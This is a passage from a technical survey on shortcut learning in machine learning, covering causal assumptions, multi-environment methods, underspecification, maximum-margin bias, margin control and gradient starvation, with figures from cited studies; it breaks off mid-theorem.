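Some of the alternative causal explanations also require a coincidence. In the variant of Colored MNIST where the colour follows the provisional label, label and colour are independent given the shape. If the colour caused the label, these data could arise only if the shape depended on both in exactly the proportions that cancel their connection. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that no such cancellation occurs. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, the data would rule out colour as a direct cause of the label.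 Faithfulness does not help with Colored MNIST itself, where shape and colour are independent given the label. This independence holds whether shape causes the label and the label causes colour, or colour causes the label and the label causes shape.

The definition needs a further qualification because direct causes are not the only features with a stable relation to the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a label with ten direct causes and compares three classifiers on two source domains and a new one. The classifier that uses the causes and an unstable feature has an error rate of at most 4% on the source domains but 49% on the new one. The classifier that uses only the causes has an error rate of 20% in all three domains. The best classifier overall uses a single feature that is an effect of the label, and its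 error rate is between 3% and 5% in all three. This result assumes that the process producing the feature stays the same in the new domain. The two-world example avoids the question of definition because it specifies which correlation will break.

### What restores the distinction

Environment labels are the most obvious addition. Here is how often each feature agrees with the label once the two training environments are separated:

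| | Shape, environment 1 | Shape, environment 2 | Colour, environment 1 | Colour, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape world | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour world | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The two worlds are now easy to tell apart, provided that the core feature is the one whose agreement with the label stays constant. Pooling the data removes the information that distinguishes them. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people remove this information themselves when they shuffle data. The digits behind MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

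Data from several environments helps only if the strength of the link between the shortcut and the label differs between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with normally distributed features, in which the shortcut is an effect of the label. If the strength of that effect is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. If it varies by an amount γ, and the variation covers every direction in which shortcuts occur, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ². If the environments are hospitals, for example, halving γ would quadruple the number of examples needed from each.

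Even then, finding the core features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct data in which an exhaustive search would find the core direction from a moderate number of examples but no polynomial-time algorithm could, assuming that a certain kind of search for sparse patterns has no fast algorithm. This is a worst case, and they list conditions under which fast methods work. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy.

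Lin and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, inferring environments from the images and labels alone, as EIIL does, can make a core feature look unstable. Suppose we put every image whose shape agrees with its label in one group and the rest in another. Shape then predicts the label perfectly in the first group and is always wrong in the second, so it looks like a shortcut. The same kind of split can be made for colour, or for any other imperfect predictor.

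Such methods therefore depend on an extra assumption, usually that the shortcut is the stronger or more easily learned feature. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut agreed with it 99.9% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other. EIIL's accuracy on the worst test environment was 17%, below ERM's 57%. When they weakened the core feature's agreement to 80% and raised the shortcut's from 70% to 90% in the second half, EIIL reached 59% and ERM fell to 8%. EIIL works when its assumption about which feature is stronger is right, but one cannot confirm this from the training data.

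Lin and colleagues' method forms the environments by splitting the data by an additional variable recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. They show that the method can fail if either of two conditions does not hold. First, once the core features are known, the variable must provide no further information about the label. Second, for every shortcut, some way of splitting the data by this variable must change the shortcut's relation to the label. They trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them on Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% when they split by location, 62.5% when they split by climate, and 58.3% with ERM. They attribute the lower accuracy for climate to the first condition not holding, since climate itself helps to predict land cover.

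An experiment can also show which feature is the shortcut. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proves a related result about two correlated variables, X and Y. A learner whose reward depends only on the observed values gets no signal that distinguishes a direct effect of X on Y from a hidden common cause, but a learner that can set X and observe whether Y changes can tell them apart. In the knee example, the experiment would be to image the same patients on both scanners.

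### An apparent counterexample

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can identify the non-spurious variables behind a text or an image, whether or not anyone has recorded the shortcut. The paper applies this result to reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The result is consistent with the argument above because each of the paper's two theorems uses more than inputs and one label per input.

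The theorem for a recorded shortcut assumes that hidden variables Z generate the input through an invertible function, and that the data include a stand-in S for the shortcut, such as the length of an answer. Z consists of variables that depend on S and variables that are independent of it. The main assumption is that the probability of any event involving the dependent variables differs between at least two values of S. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of inputs and S then recovers the independent variables, up to an invertible recoding. The proof is by contradiction. The recovered variables must have the same distribution for every value of S, but if they depended on any of the S-dependent variables, their distribution would differ between two values of S by the main assumption.

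The label plays no part in this proof. The information comes from S, so somebody must already have named the shortcut and recorded it.

Dividing features by whether they are independent of S can also classify core features as spurious. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, shape and colour match in 67.5% of images. If S is the colour, then shape depends on S and by definition counts as spurious, so the theorem does not guarantee recovering it. The same would be true of bone spurs if patients with severe arthritis went to the mobile scanner more often. The guarantee covers only core features that are independent of the shortcut in the data, but the shortcuts that cause problems are the ones correlated with core features.

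The theorem for an unrecorded shortcut replaces S with several labellers. Each labeller's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If the variables and the weights vary enough, the learner can recover the set of variables that all the labellers share. In an example from Ng and colleagues, one labeller uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, so the shared set is 3 and 4. The shared set matches the core features only if every labeller uses all the core features and no shortcut influences every labeller.

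If several radiologists grade the same films and the grain of the mobile scanner influences only one of them, comparing their grades can expose it. But if it influences all of them, the comparison can't distinguish it from a real reason for the diagnosis. Keeping only the features that all the radiologists use also discards any core feature that even one of them overlooks, which is a serious limitation for the unknown concepts. For example, most clinicians fail to mention the deformed windpipe in chronic lung disease, so it would probably be among the first features lost.

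Ng and colleagues tested the version with a recorded shortcut. On synthetic data, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. They also trained reward models on shoe reviews in which positive reviews went with remarks about colour and negative ones with remarks about size, then tested them on sets where that link varied. The lowest accuracy on any test set was 0.60 for their method and 0.31 for an ordinary reward model, while random scores gave 0.49. Sentiment and topic were correlated in the training reviews, which violated the theorem's independence assumption, so this modest improvement is evidence for the practical method more than for the theorem.

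### Models that tie on the training distribution

In Colored MNIST, the rule that does best on the training distribution is wrong elsewhere. A different problem arises when many models do equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data from the training domain. The earlier regression, in which the shortcut was an exact copy of the concept, is an example because any division of the weight between the two gave zero error.

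One of the paper's examples is the standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average duration of an infection. Early case counts therefore reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Data from the early weeks fit both scenarios equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first and less than 5% in the second.

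The same paper compares 1,000 genetic risk scores and finds that how well a score worked for British people was only weakly related to how well it worked for others, with a rank correlation of 0.135. It also reports 50 image networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same, at 75.9% give or take 0.11 points, but their scores differed more on corrupted versions of the photographs.

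Current models that score almost equally on held-out data can still perform very differently on new data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a language model that transcribes speech, using 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. They repeated this with six random seeds and kept everything else the same. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. Choosing the model with the best held-out LibriSpeech score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

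All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the order of the training examples. Most of the variation remained without dropout, so the order is probably the main cause, though Ginjala and colleagues did not control every source of randomness in the hardware. A model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

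Some of the extra spread on Common Voice reflects harder recordings, but most of it came with the change of source. The variation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The experiment does not identify the features on which the six models differed, and these may not be shortcuts in the way a scanner trace is. It does show that models with similar held-out scores can differ much more on recordings from another source.

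Training on more data of the same kind, 460 hours of clean recordings instead of 100, increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37 on the study's main measures, which were of fairness between groups of speakers. Using 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the variation on most measures but did not eliminate it. Training for three passes instead of one increased it again, while the error rate on LibriSpeech stayed the same.

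Underspecification also affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to a statistical model of such comparisons in medical imaging, and finds in simulations that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

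## Why a classifier can prefer the shortcut when the core feature suffices

In Colored MNIST, colour improves the best prediction because the digit's shape does not fully determine the label. In many other image tasks, the core feature is enough to determine the label, as hair is for whether a person is blond, or the bird is for the label "waterbird", whatever the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call these perception tasks in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Once a model has the core feature, the shortcut adds no information, so the predictor with the lowest risk does not depend on it and stays accurate when the shortcut's correlation with the label changes.

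Yet networks trained by ERM on such tasks still rely on shortcuts, sometimes so heavily that they do worse than chance when the correlation reverses. The loss alone can't explain this, since a model can bring it arbitrarily close to zero using the core feature. Puli and colleagues examine which of the many low-loss solutions gradient descent approaches.

### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the model is right, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it. The weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but only their direction affects which label the model predicts.

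Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what that direction is. For large margins, the slope of the loss is about −e^(−m). An example with a margin of 5 therefore affects the update about 150 times as strongly as one with a margin of 10. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and the weights point in the direction of a positive combination of their inputs (each multiplied by its label). This is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier, the solution of

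minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights. Geometrically, its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Neither the margin nor the size of the weights appears in the empirical risk. The preference comes from gradient descent and the shape of the loss.

The direction converges to this limit very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the direction's distance from the limit is proportional to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves that distance. A tiny training loss is thus weak evidence that a model has reached its maximum-margin solution.

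The result also depends on the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended it to linear networks of any depth and to many losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial. The paper also showed that the result fails for heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues warned that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the preference, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar bias for Adam.

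### A perfect core feature beside a large shortcut

Puli and colleagues built the simplest task in which the puzzle appears. A fair coin determines the label y, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input is

x = [B·z, y, δ]

where δ consists of d − 2 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The second coordinate is the label itself, so a classifier that reads only that coordinate is right every time. The shortcut is less reliable but B times as large. The noise is unrelated to the label.

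With d = 300 and B = 10, a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9 reached 100% training accuracy. Its accuracy on 1,000 test examples with ρ = 0.1 stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹ by then, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a solution that fit the training data poorly.

Accuracy by group explains both figures. The classifier was right on about 90% of new majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and on about 30% of new minority examples. The test set has nine minority examples for every majority one, so the average is 36%. In training, however, the classifier had fitted all of the roughly 100 minority examples. The shortcut could not do this, so the classifier used the noise. Each training example has its own random δ, and with almost 300 such coordinates a classifier can find weights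 that classify those 100 examples correctly. These weights don't help on new minority examples, because their noise is different.

A network with one hidden layer of 200 units did the same when trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100. It fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes.

### What each solution costs

To see why a maximum-margin classifier might choose this over a perfect feature, compare the sums of squared weights. Write w_y for the weight on the core coordinate, w_z for the weight on the shortcut and w_e for the vector of noise weights. The margins are

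majority: w_y + B·w_z + y·(w_e·δ)

minority: w_y − B·w_z + y·(w_e·δ)

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_y = 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so the squared norm of its weights is 1. A classifier that uses the shortcut needs only w_z = 1/B to give the majority examples that margin, which contributes 1/B² to the squared norm, or 0.01 when B = 10. This weight gives each minority example a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to bring it up to 1.

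Puli and colleagues construct the noise weights by multiplying the noise vector of each of the k minority examples by its label and a common factor γ, then adding up the results. Because each minority example's own noise vector is in the sum, the weights raise its margin by about γ·d. They change a majority example's margin by a random amount of size about γ·√(kd). When d is large compared with k, the weights can therefore correct the minority margins while barely changing the majority ones. Ignoring the random changes, γ = 2/d is enough, which gives the noise weights a squared norm of 4k/d.

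The squared weight norm required is therefore roughly 1 with the core feature and 1/B² + 4k/d with the shortcut plus memorisation. With ten minority examples and d = 1,000, the second value is 0.05. Mixing the two can reduce the norm slightly further, and the mixture with the smallest norm gets about 95% of each majority example's margin from the shortcut and 5% from the core feature.

Theorem 1 of the paper makes this rigorous. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for more than N₀ training examples, of which k < n/10 are in the minority, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

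d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

The result requires a small minority, noise with many dimensions and a large shortcut. The proof puts a lower bound on the norm of every classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut, and shows that the construction above has a smaller norm. The minimum-norm classifier therefore relies more on the shortcut, so the average margin on new minority examples, w_y − B·w_z, is negative and accuracy on them is at most 50%.

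A corollary extends this conclusion to models with fewer parameters than training examples (d = τn with τ below 1), as long as k is less than both n/10 and τn/(C₁·ln 3n).

In the proof, C₁ is roughly 5.6 million and C₂ is roughly 0.69. With 1,000 training examples and a single exception to the shortcut, the theorem requires about 45 million dimensions and a B above 4,600. Under the corollary, a billion training examples could include at most eight exceptions. The proof uses loose inequalities, so the effect surely appears under much weaker conditions, but the theorem does not cover the experiment with d = 300.

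The rough calculation does not explain that experiment either. With k = 100 and d = 300, the shortcut solution has a squared norm of about 1.34, more than the core feature needs, and the mixture with the smallest norm relies slightly more on the core feature. More likely, training was still far from its limit. The shortcut's weight gets gradients ten times as large from the start, and the direction of the weights approaches its limit only logarithmically. When Puli and colleagues added an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁸ with d = 800, test accuracy rose to about 50%. A vanishing penalty leads to the same maximum-margin direction as no penalty, so the improvement suggests that the unpenalised run had not reached that direction. In this demonstration, the maximum-margin preference probably acts together with the early advantage that gradient descent gives a large feature.

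### Equal margins

A classifier that uses only the core coordinate gives every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut tends to give the majority larger margins. The maximum-margin problem allows this because it constrains only the smallest margin.

Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues shows that if d < n and every training example has the same margin b > 0, then with probability 1, w_y = b and all other weights are zero. The noise weights would have to produce prescribed values on more random vectors than there are weights, which is possible only if they are all zero. The margin conditions then reduce to w_y + B·w_z = b for the majority and w_y − B·w_z = b for the minority, so w_z = 0.

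Their remedy, margin control, replaces the logistic loss with one that falls as the margin grows, up to a threshold, and rises beyond it. They tested four versions:

- σ-damp multiplies the margin by 1 − σ(m/T) before applying the logistic loss, where σ is the logistic function and T a chosen constant. The product is largest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a margin u and then treats a margin m as 2u − m.
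- Marg-log adds a multiple of ln(1 + f(x)²) to the loss.
- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for other reasons, adds a multiple of f(x)².

None of these methods requires shortcut labels during training. On the linear task, margin control brought test accuracy to about 100% within 5,000 passes.

The harder tests used three standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or not, and gender is the shortcut; in Waterbirds, the background is the shortcut; and in CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. Puli and colleagues compared margin control with ERM and with two methods that first train an ERM model and use it to guess which examples are in the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong. Correct-n-Contrast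 (CnC) trains a second model to represent examples with the same label similarly, even if the first model treats them differently. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first when the experimenters used group labels in the validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate, and then when they used only the ordinary labels.

| Method | CelebA, groups | Waterbirds, groups | CivilComments, groups | CelebA, no groups | Waterbirds, no groups | CivilComments, no groups |
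|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CnC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |

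The right half of the table is more informative because, without group labels, JTT and CnC sometimes did worse than plain ERM, while all four versions of margin control did better. But each figure is an average over only two random seeds, and some of the spreads are wide.

Much of ERM's deficit on CelebA also comes from its settings. Choosing them with group labels raised its worst-group accuracy by 15 points without changing the loss function. ERM exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a form of L2 penalty). Every version of margin control exceeded 70% with all eight, although its own settings were tuned with group labels for each combination. In ERM's best run, the loss stayed at about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority. Puli and colleagues infer that a large learning rate and strong weight decay keep margins from growing, and so have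 a similar effect to margin control. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) supports the inference about learning rates, on tasks where the core feature is also perfectly informative.

Margin control has helped in cases its theory doesn't cover. Theorem 2 requires fewer parameters than examples. A large network can give all its training examples equal margins in many ways, including by memorising them, so something else, such as weight decay, has to determine which solution it learns. The theorem also requires a perfect core feature, and margin control helped on CelebA even though CelebA lacks one. When Puli and colleagues trained a model on a balanced subset of CelebA, many of its mistakes were pictures of blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control can't remove the shortcut in Colored MNIST, because it only affects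 which of several equally good solutions a model learns, and the best predictor there uses colour.

Lim and colleagues argue that the maximum-margin bias is not the only major cause. They prove for linear networks that a preference for the larger clusters can persist under spectral decoupling, and their earlier cluster formula shows why. The formula describes squared loss, which already pulls every margin towards the same value, yet the larger clusters still get more weight because examples vary within each cluster. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the core coordinate in Puli and colleagues' task does not vary within a class, so the model can make all margins exactly equal. Scattered data make this impossible, so the model has to balance errors in one cluster against errors in another.

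One can also keep the logistic loss and change the features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies whitening, a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In a similar synthetic task, the maximum-margin classifier relies on the shortcut when the shortcut is large enough. After whitening, the classifier's weights converge, in a particular limit of large data, to a solution that relies mostly on the core feature. As the shortcut grows, its coefficient shrinks correspondingly, so making it larger no longer gives it an advantage. Whitening doesn't require identifying the shortcut, but the proof covers only linear classifiers on fixed features.

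### Is the size of the model to blame?

An earlier explanation blamed overparameterisation, the use of models much larger than needed to fit the training set perfectly. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with a reweighted loss that gives each group equal weight regardless of its size. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks had no training errors and better average accuracy, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every width.

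They argue that training a large model favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example that the noise puts on the wrong side, a constant fraction of the dataset. Memorising takes large weights, so in their linear model the squared norm of the shortcut solution grows with the number of minority examples, while that of the core solution grows with the total number of examples. They prove that if at most one example in 2,001 is in the minority, the core feature is noisy and the shortcut is nearly noise-free, then with enough noise features the maximum-margin classifier errs on at least two-thirds of the worst group. Without noise features, the model cannot memorise examples, and minimising the reweighted loss keeps the worst-group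 error below a quarter.

This also explains why reweighting stops working in large models. The maximum-margin problem requires every example to have a margin of at least 1, whatever its weight in the loss. Discarding majority examples changes the problem because it removes some of these constraints. When Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal groups, keeping 3.4% of the data, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

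Their explanation does not cover the case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In their model the core feature is noisy, so the shortcut adds information and the best predictor uses it, as in Colored MNIST. If the core feature had no noise, a model that relied on it would have nothing to memorise, so counting memorised examples would favour that model. Puli and colleagues still find a preference for the shortcut in this case, because their shortcut feature is B times as large as the core feature and so needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

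Their linear experiment also had 300 parameters for 1,000 examples, so a classifier can prefer the shortcut without being overparameterised. The capacity to memorise still matters. In another of their runs, with 1,000 examples and d = 200, the classifier gave the shortcut some weight but scored 100% on the test set. A plausible explanation is that 200 dimensions left too little room to memorise the minority, so the classifier had to use the core feature. If so, the preference depends on the number of noise dimensions per exception to the shortcut, which can be large even when the model has fewer parameters than examples.

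### What regularisation does

If memorisation supports the shortcut, a penalty on large weights may reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, depending on the loss used. With the reweighted loss, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. That loss heavily penalises errors on the minority, so a model that can't memorise has to use features that work for both groups.

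Under plain ERM, the minority of examples where the shortcut fails contributes little to the loss. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, no L2 penalty raised test accuracy above about 50%, and strong penalties made it worse than no penalty. An L2 penalty limits the squared weights, and the shortcut, being ten times as large as the core feature, reduces the loss more for a weight of the same size.

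Regression with squared loss has no maximum-margin limit, so it isolates the effect of the ridge penalty. In this setting, the penalty itself introduces the reliance on the shortcut, as Bombari and Mondelli's earlier result showed. They measure this reliance by 𝒞, the covariance between the original label and the prediction after an unrelated core part replaces the original one. If labels and predictions both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on these mixed inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − 𝒞²), so a reliance of 0.6 guarantees an error of at least 0.4.

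Their formula for the effective ridge penalty of a wide network with a fixed random first layer bears on the question of model size. The penalty is

λ̃ = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²·p))·λ

where 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of random features and λ the penalty that the user sets. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of each unit's response. The first term does not contain p or λ. Widening the network or switching the penalty off therefore leaves it in place, while doubling the number of examples halves it. The second term shrinks as the network widens, so a given explicit penalty has less and less effect. The theorem applies when p is much larger than n and the first layer does not learn, which limits how much it says about trained networks.

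In the same paper, Bombari and Mondelli tested the role of scale by partly whitening the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks. This spread the backgrounds' variation over more directions without changing its total. At a fixed penalty, the classifier relied less on the background, and its error on ordinary test photographs rose because the background still matched the label there.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) compares L1 and L2 with penalties that use expert knowledge, including one that favours concepts named by experts and one based on estimated causal effects. The methods work when the shortcut is correlated only with known concepts, because the model can then get the same information from those concepts at a lower penalty. They mostly fail when the shortcut is correlated with unknown concepts or with the label itself, because it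 then carries information that the known concepts lack, and using it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty adds. The penalties can also suppress real features. For the knee X-ray, a penalty strong enough to remove the scanner's traces could also remove a sign of arthritis that no radiologist has named, since both fall outside the list of known concepts.

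## Why networks learn simple shortcuts first

Puli and colleagues' linear classifier was probably still far from its maximum-margin limit when it failed, so what it had learned early still shaped its predictions. Early learning matters even more in nonlinear networks. A feature that predicts the label on its own gets a training signal from the first step, while one that works only in combination with another may get almost none at first. By the time the network can learn the combination, the easier feature may already have removed most of the error.

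### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers had often credited the success of neural networks to a preference for simple functions, without defining "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a feature's simplicity by how few linear pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of all negative ones, one threshold is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so the classifier needs four thresholds.

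In one set of experiments, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and up to 249 5-slab features, each of which determined the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, a feature's values were shuffled among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 others changed nothing. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slab features were learnable. Image networks behaved the same way on pictures that stacked a handwritten zero on a car or a one on a truck. They used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had only the vehicles.

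Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. When the data had a linear feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several 7-slab features that each allowed perfect accuracy, small networks scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution, so training had missed an available predictor with lower risk. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

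The gradient formula for a single weight suggests why networks learn simple shortcuts first. In a 3-slab feature, one class lies in the middle at 0 and the other on both sides, at −1 and +1. If the two sides are equally common, the feature's average product with the label is zero, so the feature provides no signal on its own at the start of training. For a network with one hidden layer and many inputs d, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on a linear feature soon exceed those on a 3-slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, while the 3-slab weights stay near their starting values. A maximum-margin bias would instead favour a boundary that used both features, because it would lie further from the data.

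The slower feature undergoes *gradient starvation*, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a theory of it for the logistic loss in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under this loss, an example affects the weights less as its margin grows. Once one feature has given an example a margin of 4, every other feature in that example gets a signal 28 times weaker than at the start.

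Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no vertical line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could pass through a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor the usual regularisers changed this.

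One illustration of the problem is a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows predicts every move correctly, so no training error remains for it to learn chess from.

Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores proposed as a remedy, raised accuracy on the reversed test set of Colored MNIST from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned colour. On blank images that kept only the colour, it was right 9.4% of the time, exactly like the ERM network, but it was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. This result is weaker evidence for the remedy than it looks, because margin control does not change which predictor is best here, and a model that fully minimised the penalised loss would still follow colour. The trained network had not fully minimised that loss, as its training accuracy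 was 70.0%, against 85% for the colour rule. The experimenters had also used the test environment to choose its settings.

### The exclusive-or problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the competition between a core feature and a shortcut throughout training. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two bits, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third bit equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of minority examples. The remaining bits are random.

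Neither of the first two bits alone predicts the label, so the average product of each with the label is zero. For the third bit, the shortcut, this average is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. Together, the first two bits determine the label completely, so the best predictor does not need the shortcut. The network trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it cannot reduce the loss by memorising the exceptions.

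The network has one hidden layer of p neurons, and its score is

f(x) = (1/p) · [a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_p·max(0, w_p·x)]

where w_j holds the input weights of neuron j and a_j is its output weight. For each neuron, a and the length of w both start at a small value θ.

Write s for a neuron's weight on the shortcut bit. While all scores are near zero, every example has about the same error, and the main terms of the updates are

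change in s ≈ η·(½ − λ)·a  and  change in a ≈ η·(½ − λ)·s

where η is the learning rate. The factor ½ − λ is half of the shortcut's correlation with the label, because a neuron is active on about half of the inputs.

In the first, very short phase, the signs of s and a align. Initially a has size θ, but s is only one of d coordinates in a vector of length θ, so its typical size is θ/√d. Because a is larger, it determines which way s moves. If their signs differ, s shrinks to zero and then grows with the same sign as a. With d = 100, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, s typically starts at 0.1θ and changes by 0.02θ per step, so it reaches zero in about five steps.

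Once the signs agree, s and a reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially. With the same settings, they grow by about 2% per step, doubling every 35 steps. The weights on the core feature can also grow exponentially, but they start far behind. Their signal comes only from inputs on which the first two bits decide whether the neuron is active, and the extra push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction almost always equals the third bit. Majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ grows with the square of the shortcut weights.

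In the last and longest phase, these margins shrink the gradient. Let ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). The error on a majority example is now 1 − ψ(γ), which is small, and on a minority example it is ψ(γ), which is large. For the shortcut, the two groups pull in opposite directions, so its growth is proportional to

(1 − λ)·(1 − ψ(γ)) − λ·ψ(γ) = 1 − λ − ψ(γ)

For the core feature, they pull in the same direction, and the combined signal is (1 − λ)·(1 − ψ(γ)) + λ·ψ(γ). This signal is 0.5 at γ = 0 and has fallen to 2λ(1 − λ) by the time the shortcut stops growing, at ψ(γ) = 1 − λ. That is 0.18 for λ = 0.1 and 0.02 for λ = 0.01. A large shortcut weight also suppresses the core feature by almost entirely determining whether a neuron is active, which leaves few inputs on which the first two bits make a difference.

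### What the theorem proves

Theorem 3.2 of LaBonte and Muthukumar states that for a large enough constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the trained network has

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)  and  minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

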